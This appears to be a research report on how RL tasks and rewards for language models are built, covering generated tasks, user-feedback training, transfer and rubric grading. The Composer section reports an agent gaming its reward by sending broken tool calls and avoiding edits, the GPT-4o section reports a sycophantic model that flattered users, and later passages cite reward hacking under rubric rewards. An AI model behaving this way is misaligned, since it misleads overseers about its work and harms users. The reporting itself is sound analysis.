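Even with a blueprint, generated tasks often seem hard only because they are defective. Before repairs, Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, failed most of the time on 57% of the 350 tasks in the harder of Noronha's two sets. After repairs, 280 tasks remained, and the model failed most of the time on 39% of them. The number of hard tasks therefore fell from about 200 to about 109, so nearly half of the original difficulty was probably due to defects. The 39% was still higher than the 21.5% for a set of 300 tasks written by human experts, so generated tasks can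 be as hard as hand-made ones. However, people had inspected every remaining task, and the cost of generation does not include that labour.

### Adjusting the difficulty

Generated tasks, like any others, have to match the model's ability. A right-or-wrong mark varies most when the model succeeds about half the time, since the variance of the mark is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$, which peaks at one half. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, use this idea to decide how a language model should rewrite an existing task. They measure the model's success rate on it, predict how a harder, easier or merely different version would change that rate, and give each predicted rate $\tilde{p}$ the score

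$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p}-0.5)^2}{2\times 0.2^2}\right)$$

If the model solves a task 90% of the time, the method assumes that a substantially harder version would lower this to 65%, which scores 0.75. A different task of equal difficulty would stay at 90% and score 0.14, so the system chooses the harder version. For a task the model solves 10% of the time, the formula favours an easier version.

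Training on only 100 tasks made this way raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 23.0% to 29.4%. The best of the simpler recipes, which apply the same kind of rewriting to every task, reached 27.3%, so rewriting without the selection method achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Shen and colleagues adjust difficulty in a similar way. Simplifying tasks that were too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model raised its median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. After training on their full set of 4,567 environments, the model scored 12% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, improved from 40% to 43%.

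SETA also shows how much generated tasks can depend on people. Shen and colleagues started from questions and answers on programming help sites such as Stack Overflow and from data-analysis notebooks published on Kaggle, using votes and accepted answers to select reliable material. The people who wrote this material were not users of an AI product, so the approach needs no deployment, but it does need a record of problems that people have had.

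### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, the same model sets the problems and solves them. AlphaZero learned chess this way, and the rules of the game determined who won. A language model needs an equally independent check on its answers, because a model that sets a flawed problem may also accept a flawed solution.

A computer can make some practice tasks without users by running code. In one role, the model writes a short program and an input, and an interpreter, the software that executes code, runs the program to find the output. In its other role, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output without running anything. In the reverse task, the model sees the program and its output and has to find an input that would produce it, and the interpreter checks the answer by running the program again. Absolute Zero, a 2025 project, trained a model on both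 kinds of puzzle, and on puzzles in which the model had to work out a program from examples.

The model also needs an incentive to set useful problems. One simple rule gives the setter a reward of $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds, but no reward when $s$ is 0. With eight attempts per problem, the reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver can only just solve, and these get harder as the solver improves.

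The interpreter ensures that answers are graded correctly, but not that the problems are worth solving. AlphaZero's chess training aimed only at winning chess, whereas predicting the output of small, odd programs is a substitute for the skills people want. A problem setter could earn high rewards by writing ever longer chains of tedious arithmetic. Whether self-play produces broad ability therefore depends on how well skill at these puzzles transfers to other tasks.

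The closest evidence in these studies comes from ReSyn, in which a separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, created the practice tasks. Starting from about 100 topics, it wrote programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions, and 418 of these programs passed the filters. A typical puzzle is to find the path with the smallest total from one corner of a grid of numbers to the other, which a short algorithm can calculate exactly. Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test, from 65.9% to 75.2%, a relative gain of 14%. The relative gain was only 4% when the model's answers were checked against another model's solutions instead of by the programs.

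### The market for environments

Laboratories also buy tasks and environments from outside companies. One is Scale AI, a data company whose customers include Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. Chetan Rane, who leads its work on agents and environments, said in February that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is one executive's estimate about a product he sells, and it measures a share of the work, not an amount of money, but it fits the view that demand for tasks has grown quickly. Start-ups such as Mechanize also build environments to sell to AI laboratories.

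Human builders have to be thorough. Kantrowitz describes how they lay out almost every step a customer might take in environments that teach a model to use banking websites. Rane also told him that the laboratories are diverging, with some concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer tasks, so a supplier can't necessarily sell the same environment to all of them.

The published costs of automatic generation are far lower than any plausible price for hours of expert work:

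| Project | What it made | Reported cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 149 websites with 7,400 tasks | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per website | About 7 cents |
| Noronha and colleagues | 600 tasks in six fields, in under ten hours | $100 to $200 per 50 tasks | $2 to $4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 terminal tasks | 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens | 23,000 to 29,000 tokens |

These figures cover different kinds of task and leave out the researchers' time, so they show only the order of magnitude of the cost.

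### Can construction keep up?

The argument that building environments will slow AI progress starts from the claim that models learn narrowly. Rane told Kantrowitz that RL produces some general skill but has "fundamental limitations" in situations the model has not seen. If that is right, each new kind of work needs its own environments, and people who understand the work have to build them one at a time.

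The reply is that models now build most of the tasks. Suppose a laboratory wanted 10,000 tasks for each of 800 occupations, 8 million in all. If experts spent three hours on each, the work would take 12,000 people a full year. If models generated them at $4 each, they would cost $32 million, which a leading laboratory could easily afford. Ten minutes of human inspection per task would add a year's work for about 670 people. On these assumptions, checking would cost more than generation, and progress would depend on how much of the checking could be done by models.

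However, nearly all the tasks above take place in software that a program can copy, reset and inspect, and their makers know what a correct result looks like. Even in this setting, the imitation applications in CUA-Gym leave out real login procedures, network delays, connections to other companies' services and rare server failures. Its scoring programs check only the final state, so they can't distinguish a careful edit from one that destroyed a document and then recreated it. When Noronha and colleagues had a language model audit their office tasks, it gave its lowest mark, 78 out of 100, to the realism of the interface.

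A builder model can also only imitate work it knows about. It can read software manuals and published descriptions of a job, but it may not know which exceptions and workarounds take up an experienced employee's day. Experts can supply some of this knowledge. Customers of an AI product can too, because their failed requests show the developer which tasks are missing.

Better models should be better at building tasks, so the cost of checking may continue to fall. Public research has not yet proven that generated tasks can improve a model already at the frontier. Most of the models in these experiments were much weaker than the ones that made or screened their tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the stronger ones, gained three points. A more telling experiment would train a leading model on tasks it had built and screened itself, then test it on work that people had chosen independently.

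## How much do developers already train on feedback from users?

Some developers already train on what their users do, and at least one has updated models several times a day from users' responses. The published gains are mostly in making a model's help more welcome and better timed. For harder skills, such as long programming tasks, the same developers mainly credit practice in simulated environments. The leading laboratories don't publish what goes into their training, so outsiders can't tell how much it relies on users.

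Users' reactions can supply the reward for training, their work can supply realistic tasks and training text, and their complaints can reveal failures that laboratory tests missed. Using reactions as the reward requires a released model at every update, but developers can turn a failure that users find once into a laboratory test for every later model.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

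The most detailed account of users supplying the reward comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). One of Cursor's models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trained on these choices. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

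$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when $p$, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when $p$ is below that. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor gets only one reaction to each suggestion, because it can't return a programmer to the same moment the way a laboratory can restart a mathematics problem and compare 16 attempts at it. Cursor makes up for this with volume. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive per update, about five or six times the number of attempts in R1-Zero's whole training run, though not every request leads to a suggestion or to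 data that Cursor may use.

Every update requires a release, because the method is designed to learn from users' reactions to the model being updated. Jain called this approach unusual in 2025, when most other providers trained on fixed datasets or with paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. Most of the gain therefore came from interrupting people less. Developers couldn't have trained the model to do this with unit tests, because whether a suggestion is welcome depends on what the programmer wants to do next.

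### A coding agent that learns from its users

By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, an agent that reads and edits whole codebases on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for any loss of ability before releasing it.

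Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced them. The largest gain is in speed, which a laboratory can measure without users.

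The team writes that simulated environments are still the main way to train coding models and have worked very well. Live training addresses what the simulations leave out, mainly the person giving instructions, who is much harder to simulate than a computer. Researchers can train a model to play the user, but the simulated user's mistakes then become part of the training.

Composer also learned new ways to cheat during live training. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward. A neutral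 reward for doing nothing was useful in the Tab model, where the problem was interruptions, but it encouraged Composer to avoid work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users who need the work done will complain, while a simulation only records a higher score. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Users' approval doesn't always reflect what they want.

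### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

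OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It says the changes in this update together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can be enough to favor a flattering answer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and users' approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If the primary reward has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

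The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs data as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so the episode doesn't show that approval is useless as a reward. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a good sign that something went wrong.

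The company's checks before release failed for a related reason. Its laboratory tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it probably had the same flaw as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

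OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had made it clear to the company that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is also a well-documented case in which wide use exposed a failure that laboratory tests had missed. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, so it can look for the same failure in later models before releasing them. It might have found the failure without a release even the first time, since the testers' doubts hinted at the problem.

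Users can also influence a model's development without supplying any training reward. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its coding assistant, Copilot. Staff at GitHub and Microsoft try them in their daily work, and GitHub then tests the most promising ones on a small share of real requests, tracking how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions. Even if programs graded every attempt in training, users' choices would still help decide which model GitHub releases.

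### Real work as training material

The largest documented use of customers' work as training material was in training Grok 4.5, which Cursor developed jointly with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, and released in July 2026. According to Cursor, the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers and AI agents work together in real codebases. DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, so this is probably a substantial amount. The data may also capture habits that programmers rarely write down, such as how they correct an agent that has misunderstood them.

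The model learned from this data, but Cursor doesn't say whether it also turned customers' sessions into practice tasks with a reward. *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing* reports that RL did the most to improve the model's problem-solving, in environments the team built to be too hard for leading models.

Developers can also use what they know about their customers to decide which tasks to build, as the makers of CUA-Gym did with usage statistics. Cursor built the practice tasks for its Composer 2 model to reflect the most common uses of its product, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The tasks ran in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools.

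Real requests look different from the tasks in public benchmarks. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from actual coding sessions. Its median request is 390 characters long, while the median descriptions in public benchmarks run from 1,185 to 3,055 characters. The median CursorBench request leads to 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for the median solution in SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of it. One CursorBench task starts with a terse bug report that a program reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The agent has to find the cause from the source code and from server logs that also contain unrelated warnings.

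But these sessions belonged to Cursor's own engineers. A developer whose employees do the same work as its customers can therefore collect realistic tasks without releasing anything. This is easy for a company of programmers but much harder for one that wants to train a model to do accounting or nursing.

### What the data terms allow

Developers can't train on everything their users do, and the strictest limits apply to business customers. heise online's *Opt-out required* notes that Anthropic, unlike its competitors, did not train on consumers' chats until 2025. Anthropic then asked its users to choose by 8 October whether to allow it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says the data will help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning.

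| Product | Can the developer train on the data? |
|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education, and access through Anthropic's API | The 2025 change does not apply |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode on | No |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode off | Yes, including code, prompts and editing actions |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI models supplied through the code editor Zed | No, by contract |

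The Cursor terms come from Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and Zed says it holds contractual guarantees from all four providers. Providers probably exclude business use from training because of confidentiality. A company's code, contracts and customer records are valuable, and it may owe its own clients a duty to protect them. A model trained on one firm's files might reproduce parts of them for a competitor. Providers give up the data because they would lose customers if they refused to rule this out.

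The exclusion isn't complete. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, lets a company agree to share data on behalf of its employees. It wants their edit histories and prompts because anonymous statistics don't show where AI succeeds or fails on real tasks. A professional who uses Claude Code on a personal Max account and allows training on their sessions also contributes data, whatever the work is. A business that shares no files can still report that a product failed, which may be all an engineer needs to build a practice task.

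The terms also make training less dependent on the pace of releases. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps new chats and coding sessions for up to five years instead of 30 days. It could use a session from late 2025 to train a model in 2030, unless the user had deleted it.

### How much of the recent gains depended on users

User rewards probably account for a small share of the growth in mathematical and programming ability since late 2024. R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics using only rule-based rewards. Cursor is better placed than most companies to learn from users, but it attributes the improvement in its Composer 2.5 model to larger-scale training, harder environments and new training methods. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, which started from the same base model. In one kind of task, an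 agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes that later model's improvement to a larger base model and a longer RL run on problems that take many hours.

This evidence is only suggestive. Launch announcements emphasise what a company wants to advertise, and Cursor could have used customer data in either model without saying so. *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes improvements in communication style and in matching effort to the task, which existing benchmarks don't capture well. Feedback from users may matter most for qualities like these. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI continuously trains the router that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question, using signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. This improves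 the choice of model but doesn't make the models themselves more capable.

The share of gains that came from customers' data is much less certain. Grok 4.5 was trained on a very large amount of such data, but Cursor hasn't published how the model would have performed without it. Outsiders know even less about other models. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GPT-5's training methods and data as undisclosed. Anthropic hasn't said how much its users' sessions have improved its models, and Google doesn't appear to have published an account of live training as detailed as Cursor's.

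A laboratory could measure how much material from users contributes by training the same model with and without it. The comparison would still miss part of the effect, because the engineers who built the tasks for both versions would already know which failures customers had reported.

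## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, but unevenly. In one controlled experiment, practice on mathematics made a small model much better at programming, which a program can also check, but left it far behind at open-ended requests. Developers can also train on open-ended work directly by having another model grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This has produced measurable gains in medicine and science, although such grades are less trustworthy than unit tests.

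If skills transfer well enough, a laboratory could train a model on mathematics and code and get a better legal or medical assistant without ever scoring legal or medical work. Otherwise, it has to find some way to score that work, and the quality of the scoring limits what training can achieve. Epoch AI's caution that progress may not have sped up on hard-to-check tasks would matter much less to forecasts if either transfer or substitute checks worked well.

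### Changing the tasks and the reward separately

Comparisons between training on mathematics and training on conversation usually change both the tasks and the source of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, changed them one at a time. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each.

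The prompts came from three collections: competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. For the mathematics and web questions, the reward came from either a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one or a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. Chat requests have no known answer, so only the reward model could score them.

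The researchers then tested every copy on the same benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended requests, and a language model judges each response against one from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted so that longer responses gain no advantage.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
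|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

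Mathematics training with a verifier raised the programming score by 24 points, although its prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training raised the programming score by the same amount. It also improved mathematics scores nearly as much as mathematics training did, although only about 4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. The mathematics-trained model did modestly better on the AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, averaging 14.3% compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained model.

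The quality of open-ended responses depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics, but 13 points when they were web questions, which leave more room for responses to differ in ways other than the final answer. More checkable data didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3%, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

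### How much of the gain is transfer?

The rise from 4.3% to 29.9% shows that mathematics practice improved open-ended responses. But much of this gain may have come from learning to finish a response, since a model that rambles until it reaches the length limit will lose most comparisons regardless of what it knows. On another set of open-ended requests, the base model reached the limit on 25.6% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the mathematics-trained model.

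Yin and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its HumanEval score from 54.9% to 56.7%. Chat training with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score to 35.1%. This suggests that part of the transfer in the main experiment was a skill that instruction tuning would have taught anyway. The evidence isn't decisive, because the Llama model also improved little at mathematics and so may have had less to transfer.

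The improvement in mathematics itself went beyond better formatting. The team classified every error on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6% after mathematics training, while formatting errors were rare throughout.

The AlpacaEval scores also depend heavily on the judge. When the team replaced the original judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics-trained model's score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the chat-trained model's from 61.2% to 21.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, so the advantage of chat training seems real, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also somewhat favours training with a reward model, because the chat-trained model was trained to score well with one judge of conversation and then evaluated by another.

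These runs trained models on single-turn answers for only 60 rounds, compared with thousands for R1-Zero, so they don't rule out the short-timeline argument that extreme programming skill might bring general abilities with it. But if transfer were strong, the mathematics-trained models would probably have shown more of it, and training General-Reasoner-4B on many more checkable questions would have helped.

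A developer can avoid the problem by training on both kinds of task. A model trained first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model reached 83.2% on MATH-500, the best result of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. The reverse order produced lower mathematics scores and slightly higher AlpacaEval scores.

### Transfer between checkable subjects

Transfer is uneven even between subjects that all have a reliable check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge (including medical and legal exam questions) and database queries. They compressed what each model had learned into an update of 3,984 numbers, tested it on the other three subjects, and calculated an accuracy that it could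 be expected to exceed with high confidence. For a test on a new subject, this guarantee is

$$R \;\ge\; \hat{R} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $R$ is the model's true accuracy on the new subject, $\hat{R}$ is its measured accuracy, $m$ is the number of test problems, $n$ is the number of attempts at each, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and a 5% chance of failure, the guaranteed accuracy is about 2.4 points below the measured one.

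The trained model beat the base model in nine of the twelve pairings of training and test subject. Mathematics was the best subject to train on because it helped with all three others, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, on general knowledge. But training on other subjects did little for mathematics. Training on database queries lowered the mathematics result by 4 points, though some of that loss may be the safety margin.

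Training on another subject improved results on database queries by up to 7.7 points, but never brought the guaranteed accuracy above 13%. Training on the queries themselves raised the model's average score from 0.04 to 0.64, on a scale where a correct query earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a malformed one −1. Training on exam questions can't teach the task's strict output format or how to explore the database over several turns. The CUA-Gym models similarly gained much less on unfamiliar websites than on desktop software.

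The reward can also affect which skills carry over, even when two models do equally well on the task they practised. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical statements, which they made by removing a condition from true theorems. A program checked each counterexample. The model's success rate rose from 30% to 50%, whether it earned partial credit for meeting some of the conditions or credit only for refuting the conclusion.

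The team then asked the models to recognise true theorems. The base model recognised 27%, and a version that had only imitated worked counterexamples recognised none, because it had learned to produce a counterexample to everything. The model trained by RL with partial credit recognised 34%, and the one trained without it recognised 65%, although these two RL models performed equally well on the skill they had practised. The skill of the model trained by RL also carried over to ordinary school and competition mathematics, but those are closely related to the original task.

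None of these experiments tests long professional work. Yin and colleagues leave multi-step agent tasks to later research, and Zhu and colleagues exclude settings that change over time, such as live online tools. A direct test would be to train a strong model only on checkable tasks, then have experts grade its work on projects that take days, such as an audit or a legal brief, without knowing which model they were grading. Until someone does this, the claim that training on checkable tasks will make models good at professional work is extrapolated from results on short answers.

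### Grading an answer with a rubric

A rubric breaks the question "is this good?" into smaller yes-or-no questions for a judge, usually another language model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI developed a widely used version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg, whose blood is dangerously acidic, should receive in the first four hours.

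The process starts from a reference answer. In this case, the standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction can harm the patient. A language model turns the reference answer into a list of criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The training program gives these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

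For each answer that the model in training writes, the judge marks every criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one answer does the calculation correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq, while another simply recommends about 150 mEq and explains the danger of going faster:

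| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Safe dose, without calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
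| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | No | No |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The dangerous answer gets almost as much reward as the safe one. The result can also depend on the judge. The criterion about steps asks the answer to show its steps before noting the adjusted dose, so a strict judge would withhold that mark from an answer that never adjusts the dose, and its reward would fall to 0.32.

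GRPO then trains the model on these rewards, using 16 answers to each question. Fractional scores let the model learn even when none of its answers is fully right.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up the weights, perhaps because a judge that sees the whole answer can give a low mark for a dangerous dose even when the calculation is correct. A simple sum doesn't account for how some criteria depend on others, a weakness that *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also addresses.

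### What training with rubrics has achieved

Rubrics have improved models in medicine and science, by amounts too large to dismiss. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| How the model learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
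| RL, judge gives a mark with no guidance | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. A rubric without a reference answer produced about as much, and combining the two worked best.

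GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the training rewards and also graded the main tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The team also tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than those trained on scores given without rubrics. This gain is smaller than the relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, but it can't come from learning to write answers that a particular grader favors.

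Later work has made the method faster and somewhat better. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters to raise a model's rubric score in science from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a conventional 8-billion-parameter judge produced a score of 0.594 and took almost 11 times as much judging time.

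*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) combines the verdicts into a reward differently, using the method from educational testing that Epoch AI applied to its capability indices. It treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about the answer's overall quality, instead of adding up points fixed in advance, and gives more weight to criteria that sharply separate good answers from poor ones. The gain over ordinary GRPO was modest, averaging 1.7 points across four test sets in medicine, science and other subjects, and was 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest criteria in medicine and science.

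*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric training, describes systems for legal judgment, creative writing, medical consultation and research planning. It also cites a project in which models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, trained on complex instructions with criteria written by experts, improved on agent benchmarks they had not practised. This is some evidence that skills learned from approximate checks can transfer to longer tasks, though agent benchmark tasks are still much shorter than most professional projects.

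### Who writes the criteria, and can judges apply them?

Language models write most of the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote those for the 20,000 medical questions in the main Scale AI training set, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote those for a similar number of science questions, with about 7.5 criteria each. Humans contributed mostly to the reference answers, some of which came from experts and some from stronger models.

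On HealthBench, rubrics that models wrote from reference answers worked as well for training as physicians' own. But models seem to write worse rubrics for difficult cases. The survey cites a test in which leading models judged 1,147 pairs of responses that were hard to tell apart. Replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved their accuracy by 27% on average. The models' criteria tended to focus on surface features such as format and length, and to neglect unstated requirements such as safety or whether a plan was feasible. Both findings can hold if most training questions are routine, because a rubric can be good enough to teach a weak model and still fail to distinguish two strong answers.

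It is less clear how often judges agree with experts. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that medical practitioners had approved, deliberately edited a copy of each to make it worse, and measured how often judges picked the approved version. Judges of every size did so more often when given rubrics, and smaller judges improved the most. However, spotting a deliberately worsened answer is easier than choosing between two plausible recommendations, which experts themselves might disagree about.

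Judges also disagree with each other. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge. However, a panel of human experts might be most useful on the answers that were left out.

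### Does a rubric remove the difficulty or move it?

A rubric may only move the difficulty of judging open-ended work to the people or models that write and apply the criteria. In the bicarbonate example, someone had to know that 150 mEq was a safe dose to write the criterion, so the rubric contained the solution. Nobody can write a criterion like that for a question with no agreed answer, such as whether two companies should merge. The criteria for a report on the merger would have to be general, for example "considers the regulatory risks", and judging whether the report does this well enough can be nearly as hard as writing it.

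The evidence partly supports this. When Gunjal and colleagues replaced the rubrics written for each question with one fixed list of criteria, such as conciseness, the trained model did worse. The fixed list left out each question's specific requirements and common mistakes.

The model also stops learning from the criteria once every attempt meets all of them, even if the answers still have faults that nobody listed. Researchers therefore rewrite the criteria during training, which requires someone or something to keep noticing what is still wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another weakness, which is that a judge's bias toward long or flattering answers becomes part of the reward.

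Approximate checks have still produced gains, some of which exact checks confirm. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the reward model had no access to the correct answers, but it raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as the verifier did. Its score only estimated which response people would prefer, and that was close enough to correctness to train on. Because training averages over many attempts, a reward can sometimes be wrong, as long as it favours better answers more often than worse ones and its errors don't all point in the same direction.

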